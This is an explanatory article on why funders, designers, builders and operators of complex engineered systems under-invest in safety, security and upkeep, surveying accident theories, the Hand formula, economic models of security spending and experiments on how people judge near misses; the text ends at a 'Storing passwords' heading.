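# Neglect of safety, security and upkeep in complex engineered systems, including AI

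## What neglect means for a complex engineered system

Complex engineered systems include airliners, power grids, chemical plants, hospitals and large software services. According to an old claim, the people who fund, plan, design, build and use these systems regularly put less into safety, security and upkeep than the stakes warrant. Safety means protection against accidental harm, and security means protection against deliberate attack. Upkeep is the inspection, repair, updating and replacement that a system needs once it is in service. Deferred maintenance is upkeep that was due but that somebody put off. The claim of neglect is easy to make after a disaster but harder to test, because someone has to work out how much the stakes warrant and because many disasters have other causes.

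### The system and the people who decide

A complex engineered system, such as an airline flight, is a designed system of many interacting technical and human parts whose joint behaviour nobody can work out by examining each part separately. *Safer Complex Systems* (McDermid, Burton and colleagues, 2021) uses aircraft to distinguish the failure of a part from the failure of a system. When a badly made brake seizes and a tyre bursts on landing, a part has failed. The Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019 were system failures, because the danger arose from how the aircraft and its pilots behaved together. Engineers who knew every part might still have missed this danger, though a simulation that included pilots could have revealed it. Complexity in this sense has little to do with size. McDermid and colleagues count even small systems that use machine learning as likely cases, especially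 if they keep learning in operation.

Five roles settle how much protection such a system gets.

| Role | Safety | Security | Upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor, who pays | How much money and time protection gets | Whether defence against attack has a budget | Whether repair money continues after opening day |
| Planner, who sets scope and schedule | How much testing fits before the deadline | Which attackers to prepare for | How often the system may stop for work |
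| Designer | Which hazards to remove and which to guard against | How far a break-in can spread | Whether workers can reach and replace a worn part |
| Builder | Whether the work matches the design | Whether parts and code come from suppliers worth trusting | What records the repair crew inherits |
| User, who runs and maintains it | Whether to stop when something looks wrong | When to install updates | Which repairs to do this year |

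One organisation can hold several roles. An airline that orders, flies and repairs its own fleet is both sponsor and user. British construction law sets out part of the division of responsibility. The client who commissions a project must ensure that it gets sufficient time and resources, according to *Managing health and safety in construction*, guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE. Designers must remove foreseeable risks where they can and reduce the rest. HSE's *Designers* lists future maintenance and demolition workers among the people those risks could affect. Decisions in early development also account for a high proportion of a system's lifetime cost, according to *Safely managing the emergent properties of complex systems*, a briefing from the Institution of Engineering and Technology.

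People in later roles, such as assembly, can still spoil a good design. Downer's *Anatomy of a Disaster* (2010) describes how workers assembling early Boeing 737s joined fuselage sheets with an epoxy tape that had to stay refrigerated until it was in place. The joint was weaker if the tape was too cold and gathered condensation, or if it was too warm and cured early.

### Error, wrongdoing and reasonable economy

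Neglect, used here more narrowly than in everyday speech, means failing to take a protective measure whose expected benefit to everyone affected outweighs the burden of taking it, when someone knew the measure was needed or could easily have found out.

Neglect does not include ordinary error, where people try to do the right thing and get it wrong. The psychologist James Reason (1990), in *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems*, distinguished active failures from latent ones. Active failures do harm at once and usually come from front-line operators. Latent failures lie dormant until something sets them off, and usually come from designers, managers, regulators and maintenance staff. In 1987 the British ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge with its bow doors open because of an oversight, an active failure by the crew. The crew was also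 overworked and short-handed, and management was pressing it to keep a tight schedule. If there was neglect, those arrangements are the place to look for it.

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body, reviewed 180 reports of significant events at nuclear plants in 1983 and 1984 and found 387 root causes. It attributed 52% to human performance, 33% to design and 7% to manufacturing. From these figures, Reason estimated that operators had initiated only about 8% of the total. This is good evidence of where causes arise, but weak evidence of neglect. The largest human category was deficient procedures or documentation, and the count doesn't show whether a deficient procedure was a competent author's slip or the result of saving on review. Reason also regarded some bad decisions as an unavoidable part of designing and managing anything.

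Deliberate wrongdoing also differs from neglect, since it involves an intent to harm, deceive or break a rule. The two often occur together, especially in security. In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, Judge Learned Hand (1947) recalled an earlier case in which boys cast a power boat loose from its moorings in Brooklyn and it collided with another vessel. The boat had no watchman aboard, and the court cleared its owner. The boys did wrong, but that does not settle whether a watchman would have been worth the wages.

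Hand's own case supplied the standard method for answering it. In January 1944 the barge *Anna C*, loaded with flour, broke adrift in New York harbour, was holed by a tanker's propeller and sank. Two tugs close by had pumps that could have kept her afloat, but her attendant had gone ashore the evening before and nobody aboard saw the leak. Hand reasoned that the owner's duty depends on the probability of an accident, P, the loss if it happens, L, and the burden of adequate precautions, B. The owner is liable if

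B < P × L.

Leaving out a precaution is reasonable when its burden (B) is greater than the probability of harm (P) times the size of the loss (L). Judge Hand accepted that the barge's attendant could not always stay aboard. He required someone to be there only during daylight working hours, when wartime traffic meant barges were constantly being moved. The owner had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking.

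Operators of complex systems inevitably leave some safety work undone. According to *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011), the American space shuttle flew at any given time with more than 3,000 waivers, which are permissions to launch with a potential problem not fully resolved, against a little over 4,000 of its most critical components. The paper argues that an operator who insisted on resolving every uncertainty would have to shut down most high-risk systems. The number of waivers alone does not show which of them were worth the risk.

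Hand's comparison adds up everyone's gains and losses. The law article *The Disaggregated Hand Formula* calls this ethically controversial and proposes comparing the heaviest burden on any one person with the heaviest expected loss to any one person. On that view, a precaution that costs a million people a dollar each could be obligatory if it protects a few people in grave danger, even when its total cost exceeds the total expected loss it prevents. The definition of neglect used here compares totals, so it is usually the more lenient standard in such cases.

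### Accidents that nobody could have foreseen

The most serious alternative to neglect as an explanation is the theory that some accidents happen however hard everyone tries. *Accidents, Normal*, by the sociologist Charles Perrow, sets out this theory, which is best known from his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*. Every part of a system can fail, so engineers add backups, buffers and alarms. Occasionally two or more small failures combine in a way that no designer anticipated and get past all of these safeguards. This is likely when a system has both interactive complexity, which means that parts affect one another in ways operators cannot see or do not expect, and tight coupling, which means that there is so little slack that trouble spreads before anyone can step in. A dam is tightly coupled but its failures are easy to follow, while a university has many unexpected interactions but enough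 slack to find a substitute for an absent teacher. A nuclear plant has both properties, and Perrow calls its accidents "normal", meaning that they are inevitable, however rare.

His model case is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, in which over half the reactor core melted. Moisture from a blocked filter tripped valves that fed cold water to the plant. Backup valves were shut, and a tag hanging from a switch hid the light that would have warned the operators. A relief valve malfunctioned while its indicator gave a false reading. Three of the four failures had happened before, and staff could easily have handled any one of them alone. Together they confused the operators, who followed their training and made matters worse.

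If that account is right, looking for the neglected precaution is a mistake, and adding precautions may do harm. At the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted. Perrow proposes redesigning the most dangerous systems, shrinking them or giving them up.

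By Perrow's own account, his theory of normal accidents covers rather few accidents. He describes accidents caused by component failure as vastly more frequent than normal accidents, and as preventable. In *Getting to Catastrophe* (2012), he attributed Bhopal, Chernobyl, the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill and Fukushima to management failures. Fukushima's operator, TEPCO, had by then admitted that it ignored warnings about earthquakes and tsunamis. Even Three Mile Island, the theory's model case, is disputed. Hopkins (2001), in *Was Three Mile Island a 'Normal Accident'?*, argues that management failures readily explain it, and an account published by the National Academies blames awkward machinery, poorly trained or incompetent operators, and regulation that lulled management into neglecting its responsibilities. Perrow grants that the company did not seem to have tried very hard, but he argues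 that trying hard would only have postponed an accident of this kind, a claim that one plant's history cannot settle.

The argument that inevitability excuses everyone also has a gap. Dulac and colleagues accept that complexity and tight coupling raise the risk, but object that Perrow treats backups as the only engineering remedy. Engineers can also substitute harmless materials, separate parts that need not interact, and provide lifeboats without predicting every way a ship might sink. Perrow himself sees no engineering need to put pools of spent fuel on top of nuclear plants. An accident may therefore be beyond the operators' control even though the designer or sponsor who chose the tightly coupled layout years earlier had a safer, affordable alternative. Whether that choice was neglect depends on what the alternative would have cost.

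Downer adds another class of blameless accident, the epistemic accident, which follows from a well-founded belief that turns out to be false. In his example, an Aloha Airlines 737 lost an eighteen-foot strip of fuselage at 24,000 feet in April 1988, and a flight attendant died. Boeing had designed the skin so that a tear would stop at a strap or, at worst, run 40 inches, and engineers believed that no crack could grow from invisible to 40 inches between two inspections. In fact, many tiny cracks along a line of rivets could join up at once. American investigators, however, faulted the airline's maintenance programme. By Downer's account, the belief was no longer reasonable after the accident, so an airline that ignored the same cracking in 1990 could not offer the same excuse.

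### Three tests

The definition gives two tests for any single lapse. The knowledge test is whether someone at the time knew of the hazard or could have discovered it cheaply. The cost test is whether the remedy cost less than the loss it could be expected to prevent. The *Anna C* case meets both, because anyone working in the crowded harbour knew that barges came loose, and the attendant was already hired. On Downer's reading, the Aloha accident does not meet the knowledge test.

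Neither test can show that neglect is systematic, meaning that it leans the same way across roles, sectors and periods. Showing that requires a direction test, which checks whether errors are mostly towards too little protection. People who judge risks badly but without bias will spend too much on some precautions and too little on others. A fair count therefore has to include excessive precautions, such as unneeded guards and parts replaced years early, which seldom make the news.

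### When putting off a repair pays

Deferred maintenance is the commonest place to apply the cost test, and the arithmetic is short. Suppose a repair costs C = $2 million, the interest rate is r = 8% a year, and a failure would cost everyone together L = $300 million. Waiting a year saves the interest on the money, rC = $160,000. It also leaves in place for that year the chance of failure, p, that the repair would have removed, at an expected cost of pL. Waiting pays only if

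p < rC/L = $160,000 / $300,000,000 ≈ 0.05%,

or about one chance in 1,900. If the true figure is 1%, the owner saves $160,000 by waiting and exposes everyone to an expected loss of $3 million, more than the price of the repair.

The same threshold applies when choosing whether to make a repair that lasts indefinitely or never make it. The repair removes an expected loss of pL every year, which is worth pL/r today. This exceeds C exactly when p exceeds rC/L. If others would bear nine-tenths of the loss, the owner's threshold would be about 0.5%.

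The rule leaves out several things. One is that damage spreads, so the repair may cost more next year. If that cost grows at a rate g, waiting saves only (r − g)C. At 5% growth the threshold drops to 0.02%, and at 8% waiting saves nothing.

A harder problem is that nobody knows p to within a few hundredths of a percentage point. A clean record is little help, because a structure with ten times the break-even risk would still have about a 75% chance of lasting fifty years without failing. Perrow reports that after the gas leak at Bhopal in India killed thousands of people in 1984, the American government counted 17 releases in the United States over 20 years with the same catastrophic potential. In those cases, the other conditions for a catastrophe happened to be missing.

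Uncertainty can also be a reason to wait. If an inspection next spring will show whether the repair is necessary, keeping the $2 million until then has some value. Repair crews also make mistakes, and maintenance errors played a major part in the nuclear events that Reason reviewed. The p in the formula must therefore be the risk the repair removes minus any risk it introduces.

### What each kind of evidence can establish

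Economists and sociologists can use theory to predict where to expect neglect or care, but those predictions still need checking. Experimenters can make the cost test exact by fixing the odds and the payoffs, but their subjects are not running a chemical plant. Data on spending and repair backlogs show scale, but a backlog in dollars measures only postponed work until someone weighs each item against the risk it leaves in place.

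Accident investigators can often establish who knew what and when, as the knowledge test requires, although hindsight bias makes the warnings look clearer than they were. Their cases are also a skewed sample because, as Perrow complains, investigators who find conditions A and B after an accident seldom visit the plants that had A and B but no accident. *Preventing slips, overruns, and cancellations* (2020) notes that accident reports from different industries identify similar causes, but given this skew, the similarity is limited evidence of a systematic pattern. Some of it may also come from shared methods, since *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* (2025) finds that the model of causation an analyst starts from influences the result.

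Researchers who work inside organisations can watch people handle warnings before the outcome is known, though usually at only a few sites. The direction test depends most on sectors with good records, because overspending would show up there. If enough of these sectors spend on protection well past the break-even point, the claim of a general tendency towards neglect fails, even if bridges are neglected and servers are left unpatched elsewhere.

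## Why theory predicts neglect, and where it predicts care

The break-even rule for a repair compares its cost with the loss to everyone, but the person who decides may bear a different cost or loss. An owner may have to pay for only part of the damage, or a manager may expect to change jobs before the decay shows. Economists and safety researchers have modelled several such situations, and most of their models predict neglect under some conditions and care under others. One model implies that a sensible firm leaves a good deal of risk in place.

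### When other people bear the loss

Suppose the owner bears only a share s of the loss. Putting the repair off for a year still saves the interest, rC, but the owner's own expected loss is now psL instead of pL. Waiting pays the owner if

p < rC/(sL).

With the earlier figures (a $2 million repair, 8% interest and a $300 million loss), the owner's break-even chance of failure is about 0.05% a year when s is 100%. It rises to 0.5% when s is 10% and to 5% when s is 1%.

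If a structure has a 1% yearly chance of failing, an owner who bears a tenth of the loss still repairs it, because repair is worthwhile for that owner at any risk above 0.5%. An owner who bears a hundredth of the loss waits, saving $160,000 at an expected cost of $30,000 to the owner and $2.97 million to everyone else. Cost-sharing therefore leads this owner to neglect the repair only when the yearly risk is between 0.05% and 5%. Below that range the repair isn't worth making for anyone, and above it even this owner makes it.

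Courts can in principle bring s back to 100% by making owners pay for the harm they cause. In *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan describe two ways this can fail. Either nobody takes the owner to court, or the owner cannot pay the award. They criticize earlier work for conflating the two, which have different effects. If nine claims in ten never reach a court, s is about 10% for accidents of every size. But an owner with $30 million in assets can lose no more than that, so its threshold stays at 0.5% whether the accident would cost $300 million or $3 billion. For the larger accident, the threshold for everyone together falls to 0.005%. Limited assets should therefore produce the worst neglect where a small firm can cause a very large disaster.

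As an exception, a firm whose assets fall only a little short of the possible loss may take more care than one that could pay for the whole loss. If an accident would bankrupt the firm, it would lose any money it had saved by skimping on precautions, so precautions effectively cost it less than their price.

Governments often respond by making owners buy insurance. According to *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* (Shavell, 2005), this tends to improve care when insurers can observe how careful their customers are, and to weaken it when they can't. An insurer that can't tell whether a firm inspects its tanks has to charge careful and careless firms the same premium. Compulsory insurance can also keep firms with few assets out of worthwhile activities.

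Cash machine fraud is a rough test of the cost-sharing model, because countries differed in who bore the loss. In the United States, a bank that disputed a customer's complaint had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. The computer scientist Ross Anderson reports in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) that banks in those three countries grew careless and eventually suffered widespread fraud, while American banks suffered much less.

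That fits the model, but surprisingly, the American banks spent less on security than the European ones, and spent it more effectively. Anderson recalls in *Security Economics* (2012) that this puzzled him for years, until the economist Hal Varian suggested that the law had made British banks lazy by shielding them from the losses. A comparison of a few countries that differ in many other ways cannot prove this explanation, but it does show that a large security budget is poor evidence of care.

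The owner of a system may bear almost none of the harm caused by neglecting it. Varian observed that computer users might pay $100 for software that protects their own machines, but would hardly pay $1 to stop attackers from using those machines against Amazon or Microsoft. In *Economics and Internet Security*, Moore and Anderson (2011) apply the same reasoning to organisations, whose systems often fail because the people defending them do not bear all the losses from failure.

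### Buyers who cannot see quality

Competition would correct some of this if buyers paid more for safer products. The economist George Akerlof explained in 1970 why they may not, and Anderson retells his argument with a used-car market. There are 100 good cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones, or lemons, worth $1,000 each. Only the sellers know which is which. Buyers who think the odds are even will offer $2,000, but at that price nobody sells a good car. Once buyers notice, the price falls to $1,000 and only lemons sell.

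Software security works in much the same way. Suppose a secure version of a program costs $20 more per copy to make and would save each customer $50 in losses. Customers who can't tell the versions apart will pay the same for both, so a vendor who builds the secure one earns $20 less per copy and soon stops. Customers and vendors together are then $30 per copy worse off than if the secure version were sold. This happens even though customers bear the whole loss from insecure software, because they can't tell which version is worth paying more for.

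The argument depends on sellers having no believable way to prove quality. An outside test could prove it if the tester had a reason to be strict. Under the American government's Orange Book scheme for computer security, the government tested products it would rely on itself. A later European scheme made the vendor pay for the test, and the international Common Criteria kept that arrangement, so vendors had a reason to look for the easiest tester. Anderson worked on half a dozen or so disputed Common Criteria cases and found every result unsatisfactory. But disputed cases are likely to be the bad ones, so they don't show how often the scheme fails.

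Software vendors would have a reason to release early even if buyers could judge quality. Each new user makes a platform more useful to the others, so a vendor that gets ahead tends to stay ahead. A platform also needs outside developers to write programs for it, and strict security makes their work harder. Anderson calls it perfectly rational in many such markets to ship a product first and fix it two versions later. This is rational for the vendor, but whether it counts as neglect depends on the total harm the early flaws cause.

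### The capability trap

Liability and hidden quality cannot account for an owner who loses money by skipping its own repairs. Repenning and Sterman (2001), in *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, offer an explanation that needs no outside victims. Their model starts from the relation

output = effort × capability,

where effort is the time people spend producing and capability is how much each hour yields. Capability erodes as machines wear out and procedures go out of date. Only time spent on upkeep and improvement restores it, and the restoration takes a while.

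In a small example, a workshop has 40 staff hours a week and spends 32 on production and 8 on upkeep. Each production hour yields 10 units, so the workshop makes 320 a week. Without upkeep, capability falls by 5% a month. Eight hours of upkeep a week exactly make up the loss, four hours make up half of it, and twelve hours restore one and a half times the loss. The table gives weekly output if the manager changes the split between production and upkeep and then keeps it fixed.

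| Weekly upkeep | At once | After 5 months | After 12 months | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 360 | 319 | 277 | 180 |
| 8 hours | 320 | 320 | 320 | 320 |
| 12 hours | 280 | 312 | 344 | 420 |

Halving upkeep raises output by an eighth and keeps it above the old level of 320 for almost five months. When output falls below 320, the manager can cut the remaining four hours of upkeep. Output jumps to 355, but three months later it is down to 304 and there is no upkeep left to cut. In this capability trap, pressure for output crowds out upkeep, which lowers performance and so increases the pressure. The trap arises because the damage takes time to show. The figures are invented, and the last column exaggerates the benefit of extra upkeep, which would bring diminishing returns in a real workshop.

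Repenning and Sterman explain why managers often learn the opposite. Suppose a manager who believes that staff are slacking demands six more productive hours a week from each of them. The staff find two hours by cutting breaks and web-surfing, and quietly take the other four from training and upkeep. The manager sees output rise by six hours' worth and concludes that there were six hours of slack, three times the true amount. When capability falls months later, the obvious explanation to the manager is that staff are slacking again.

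Workers also hide problems from the manager. At one firm, engineers called the weekly progress review the "liars' club", because everyone overstated their progress and hoped that somebody else's defects would be discovered first. Promotion makes this worse, because people get noticed for rescuing a failing project but not for preventing the failure. An engineer at a car company explained this in the remark that became the article's title.

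The theory came out of fieldwork. Repenning and Sterman began with two improvement programmes at a large carmaker, which they analyse in a companion paper, *Capability Traps and Self-Confirming Attribution Errors*, and went on to do more than a dozen case studies in industries that included semiconductors, chemicals, oil and telecommunications. At the chemicals company DuPont, as at the British banks, heavy spending went together with poor protection. A 1991 comparison with competitors found that DuPont spent 10–30% more on maintenance per dollar of plant value than the industry leaders, yet its plants were running 10–15% less of the time. Its mechanics were busy with breakdowns.

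DuPont staff turned a model of the trap into a role-playing game, in which players who increased planned maintenance saw costs rise and running time fall before both improved. Plants that adopted the programme by the end of 1993 cut direct maintenance costs by an average of 20%, while costs rose by 7% at 23 comparable plants that did not. The plants that adopted it may have had keener managers, which could explain part of the difference. At BP's refinery in Lima, Ohio, which took up the game in 1994, maintenance costs rose 30% in the first six months, but the average time between pump failures eventually grew from 12 months to 58. Lima had no comparison group.

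A team at the Lima refinery stopped it from burning off butane, which took two weeks and $5,000 and saved $1.5 million a year. People on the team had known about the waste, and how to end it, for eight years. The case meets both the knowledge test and the cost test. The company itself was losing the money, so bearing the whole loss evidently doesn't guarantee that an owner will fix a problem.

The same loop can also improve a plant's condition. A plant that gets ahead has fewer breakdowns, which frees mechanics for planned work, which prevents more breakdowns. Two plants with the same owner and equipment could therefore end up in very different condition because one had a bad year long ago. Rescuing a neglected plant also requires someone who will tolerate the dip in output. At DuPont, company-wide job cuts later weakened the programme. *The Capability Trap* (2017) extends the idea to the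 collapse of the I-35 bridge in Minneapolis, the cost of American health care and child abuse. An explanation this broad can't account for any one of these cases without figures on time and capability.

### Drift towards the boundary

The capability trap concerns how much upkeep an organisation does. In *Risk management in a dynamic society*, the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen (1997) focused more on how ordinary work gradually changes. He pictured this work as a point moving in a space with three boundaries. Beyond one the business fails financially, beyond another the workload becomes unacceptable, and beyond the third the work becomes unsafe.

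Managers try to avoid financial failure by demanding efficiency, and staff try to avoid overload by looking for easier ways to do the job. People also constantly vary how they work to suit the circumstances, which Rasmussen compared to the random movement of gas molecules. The two pressures tend to turn this variation into a steady drift towards the safety boundary.

Backups make the drift harder to notice, because a lapse in one has no visible effect while the others hold. Suppose a plant has three independent barriers against a dangerous leak, and each is out of order 1% of the time. All three are down together one-millionth of the time. If three separate crews each save money by letting their own barrier's downtime rise to 10%, that share rises to one-thousandth. These three tenfold increases have made the danger a thousand times greater, without any crew seeing a leak.

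Rasmussen found this pattern in the *Herald of Free Enterprise* disaster at Zeebrugge. Different people had made decisions about the ship's design, the berths, the cargo, passenger numbers, the timetable and the crew's working hours. Each was trying to keep costs down in one area, and none could easily see how the others had already used up the safety margin. On his account, if the final mistake had been avoided, some other ordinary variation would have set off the accident later.

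Rasmussen argued from court reports on Zeebrugge, Bhopal, Chernobyl and the Flixborough chemical plant explosion in England that cost pressure had weakened the defences together, so their failures were not independent. This directly challenges Perrow's theory, in which small failures happen to coincide. But the reports cover only disasters. An organisation that drifted some way towards disaster and then stopped would not have ended up in court, so the reports cannot show how often that happens.

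The model also gives neither the speed of the drift nor the location of the break-even point. If an organisation starts with far too much margin, using some of it up benefits everyone, and only drift past the break-even point is neglect. Rasmussen thought that working close to a known boundary could be safer than insisting on excessive margins that pressure would wear away unpredictably. He expected people to adapt to extra margin by using it, and safety campaigns to work only as long as they kept up the pressure. He preferred to make the boundary visible and let people practise coping near it.

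### How much risk a sensible firm accepts

It may also make financial sense for a firm to leave a gap in its defences. In *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, Gordon and Loeb (2002) worked out how much a firm should spend on protecting a set of information. The firm's expected loss is the chance of an attack, times the chance that the attack succeeds, times the money the firm would lose. Extra spending makes an attack less likely to succeed, but each further dollar helps less than the one before. The firm should stop when the last dollar reduces its expected loss by exactly a dollar.

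In one simple version, spending z divides the expected loss by 1 + αz, where α measures how effective the spending is. The firm's total expected cost is

E/(1 + αz) + z,

which is lowest at z = (√(αE) − 1)/α. If α is 0.00001 and E is $400,000, the best outlay is $100,000, a quarter of the expected loss. It halves the expected loss to $200,000. Another $100,000 would take off only a further $67,000 or so, and so the firm rightly lives with the rest. If E were $100,000 or less, the best outlay would be nothing.

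Gordon and Loeb studied two broad families of such formulas and proved that the best amount to spend in both is always below 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss. In one family, it makes sense to spend nothing on the most vulnerable information. For example, if dozens of people inside and outside a firm already know that it plans to sell a division, watching all of them would cost more than the secret is worth.

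The 37% ceiling has become well known, but it doesn't hold in general. The Robert H. Smith School of Business (2007), where both men taught, summarised the result as showing that firms should generally spend only a small fraction of the expected loss. Willemson (2006), in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, had already found formulas that meet all the original conditions and justify spending up to 50%. When he relaxed a technical condition on smoothness, the justified share could come arbitrarily close to 100%. For example, if $390,000 would eliminate an expected loss of $400,000 and smaller sums would reduce the loss only proportionately, the firm should spend the full $390,000. Willemson also saw no reason to think that either of the original families of formulas described a real system. An auditor therefore can't use 37% to judge whether a particular firm spends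 too much or too little.

Gordon and Loeb excluded catastrophic losses and the protection of public assets, and they counted only the firm's own losses, which limits how well their model applies to complex engineered systems. If the $400,000 in the example above is the expected loss to everyone and the firm bears half of it, the firm's optimal spending drops from $100,000 to about $41,000. If it bears a quarter, its optimal spending is zero. The formula can justify leaving some risk unprotected, but it also shows how quickly a reasonable budget can turn into neglect when others bear part of the loss.

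Attackers have an advantage that defenders can't remove on any reasonable budget. Anderson imagines a program with a million flaws, each of which would take a tester a billion hours on average to find. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year finds about one flaw a year. A defender with 10 million hours finds about 10,000 (Anderson writes 100,000, but his assumptions give a tenth of that), so the chance that the defender already knows the attacker's flaw is about 1%. On those numbers, a successful break-in is weak evidence that the defender was careless. It would be stronger evidence if a single cheap change, such as a better compiler, could have removed that whole class of flaws.

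### Slow decay and sudden disaster

In *The Strategy of Economic Development* (1958), the economist Albert Hirschman predicted that developing countries would maintain things whose neglect soon leads to a visible disaster, such as aircraft, and neglect things that decay slowly, such as roads. If he was right, a country short of money and engineers could run a well-kept airline while its roads fell apart, and a general lack of skill would not explain the poor state of the roads.

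His argument combines two conditions, how quickly the harm arrives and how visible it is. Speed affects whether the person who skipped the work is still around when the harm arrives. An official who expects to stay in a post for four years can cancel the resurfacing of a road that will stay usable for eight, and leave the bill to a successor. Visibility affects whether anyone can connect the harm with the decision. After a crash, investigators ask for the maintenance records, but drivers on a rough road seldom know which year's budget is to blame. Skipped upkeep should therefore be most common where decay is both slow and hard to trace. The grace period in the capability trap is the same delay between skipped work and harm, within a single plant.

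Airlines may take more care than highway departments because they bear more of the loss when something fails, and the speed of failure may have little to do with it. An airline that loses an aircraft loses an expensive asset and many customers, and its own crew are on board. A highway department pays for almost none of the axles broken on its roads.

Some parts of an aircraft also fail slowly. The cracks in the Aloha Airlines fuselage spread over many flights before the skin tore. Hirschman's prediction probably works better for individual parts and tasks than for whole industries. Software patching is closer to road repair than to engine maintenance, because a program that misses a security update runs as before, at least until somebody attacks it.

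### Where the models disagree

Once a neglected bridge has collapsed, any of these models can explain the neglect. They are easier to tell apart in cases where one predicts neglect and another predicts care or reasonable economizing.

| Situation | Why expect neglect | Why expect care or reasonable economy | Observation that would tell them apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner bears the whole loss and decay is slow | Capability trap: managers cut upkeep to meet this month's target | Cost-sharing: the owner gains from every repair that pays | Whether cheap repairs that would save the owner money stay undone for years |
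| Failure is sudden and public, but outsiders bear most of the loss | Cost-sharing: waiting is cheap for the owner | Hirschman: a prompt, visible disaster keeps people careful | Whether upkeep improves when a new law shifts the loss to owners and the equipment stays the same |
| Several backups stand between a lapse and a disaster | Rasmussen: nobody sees a single backup decay | Hirschman, applied to the whole system: the disaster would be sudden and visible | Whether standby equipment fails surprise tests more often than similar equipment in daily use |
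| A system has run for years without an accident | Rasmussen: cost and workload keep eating into the margin | Cost-sharing, with an owner who bears the whole loss: protection holds steady if the risk does | Whether margins shrink past break-even in quiet years when the hazard has not changed |
| A vendor leaves a known weakness in its software | Lemons: customers cannot see the fix, so they won't pay for it | Gordon and Loeb: the fix may cost more than the loss it prevents | Whether vendors fix such weaknesses once buyers can see reliable test results |

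## Experiments on how people judge near misses, security and protection

Experimenters can set the odds of disaster, the cost of preventing it and what the decision-maker knows, whereas accident investigators have to reconstruct them. Psychologists and computer scientists have used this control to study how people judge near misses, what programmers do about security when nobody asks for it, and how much people will pay to make success more likely.

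### Judging a lucky escape

A near miss is an event that could have ended in disaster but by luck did not. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. Participants rated the manager about as highly after the near miss as after the success. Their ratings after the failure were significantly different. NASA experience did not obviously change this pattern.

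Pilots judge flights in much the same way. Dolan (2019), in *Cognitive psychology research suggests pilots could be learning the wrong lessons*, describes an experiment by Stephen Walmsley and Andrew Gilbey in which 142 pilots read stories about someone who took off into doubtful weather and wasn't qualified to fly by instruments. The stories began identically but had three different endings: the flight was uneventful, the pilot flew into cloud but managed to turn back, or the pilot flew into cloud and crashed. Participants thought the pilot who turned back had made about as good a decision, and taken about as little risk, as the one whose flight was uneventful. Most participants flew small aircraft and had limited experience, so airline captains might answer differently.

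Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out, and it doesn't necessarily make people too relaxed about danger. All the pilots in the stories took off into the same weather, so a fair judge would have rated them alike. The mistake could just as easily be judging the pilot who crashed too harshly as judging the one who got away too leniently. An organisation that punishes bad luck harshly might make its managers overcautious. FORRT's *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, an entry in a database of replications, records a successful 2023 replication of Baron and Hershey's 1988 experiment on the bias.

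Dillon and Tinsley then tested what people do after learning of a near miss. Participants in a simulation, shown in the online supplement, entered daily operations and could consult estimates of wheel damage. They saw data on failures, and one group also read a paragraph about earlier near misses. That group chose the riskier option more often and felt less danger.

Some extra confidence after a lucky escape can be reasonable. Suppose an operator thinks that driving through a storm breaks a wheel either 10% or 40% of the time, and considers the two figures equally likely. The overall risk is then 25%. After one safe trip, the probability that the lower figure is right rises to

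0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 60%,

and the overall risk falls to 22%. An operator who already knew the true rate should not change the estimate at all. Dillon and Tinsley considered whether learning of this kind explained their results. They concluded that people felt safer without necessarily thinking that failure had become less probable.

Choosing the riskier option is a mistake only if the safer one was worth its cost. The experiment therefore shows that near misses can push people towards risk for a poor reason, but it can't show how much neglect this causes.

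### When a near miss makes people more careful

Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that people underestimated later danger and took more risk when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, but took more precautions when they saw it as a disaster that almost happened. For example, a family might see last year's hurricane as a disaster that did not occur if it left their street untouched, but as one that almost happened if a tree fell just short of a bedroom. The pattern appeared in decisions about evacuating a home, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season and drilling for oil in deep water, among people with different amounts of expertise.

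*Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2015) reports a hurricane experiment in which people who knew of an earlier near miss with no bad consequences were less likely to protect themselves than either people who knew of no near miss or people who knew of one with conspicuous bad effects. The harmless near miss made participants more optimistic but did not change their general willingness to take risks.

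Even experts became less cautious after near misses in an earlier study, Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011), *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes*. According to a press release on Newswise, specialists in risk analysis and natural disasters chose less insurance if they had experienced a near miss, as did members of the public, and some people chose none. Both groups were also less willing to evacuate after a near miss.

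But people interpret near misses differently. *A Polytomous Item Response Theory Model for Measuring Near-Miss Appraisal* describes a ten-item questionnaire, developed with 298 online respondents, that measures whether someone tends to see a near miss as a sign of vulnerability or of resilience. The scores helped predict how respondents would react to a fictional near miss. Two safety managers could therefore draw opposite lessons from the same near-miss report.

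Evidence from real hurricanes is less clear. Dillon's *Close encounters* describes Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter's study of South Carolina residents in 1996, when Hurricane Bertha missed the state and struck North Carolina, and Hurricane Fran followed. Dow and Cutter looked for signs that Bertha had made residents less willing to heed warnings about Fran, and found none. The study covered only two storms in one season, but the residents were making decisions about their own safety.

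If near misses regularly make people bolder, they could help to explain the normalisation of deviance, in which people gradually come to accept a breach of a safety norm because no disaster has followed it. The experiments cover at most a few steps of that process. Finding out whether the steps accumulate over years requires records such as NASA's files on real anomalies.

### Storing passwords

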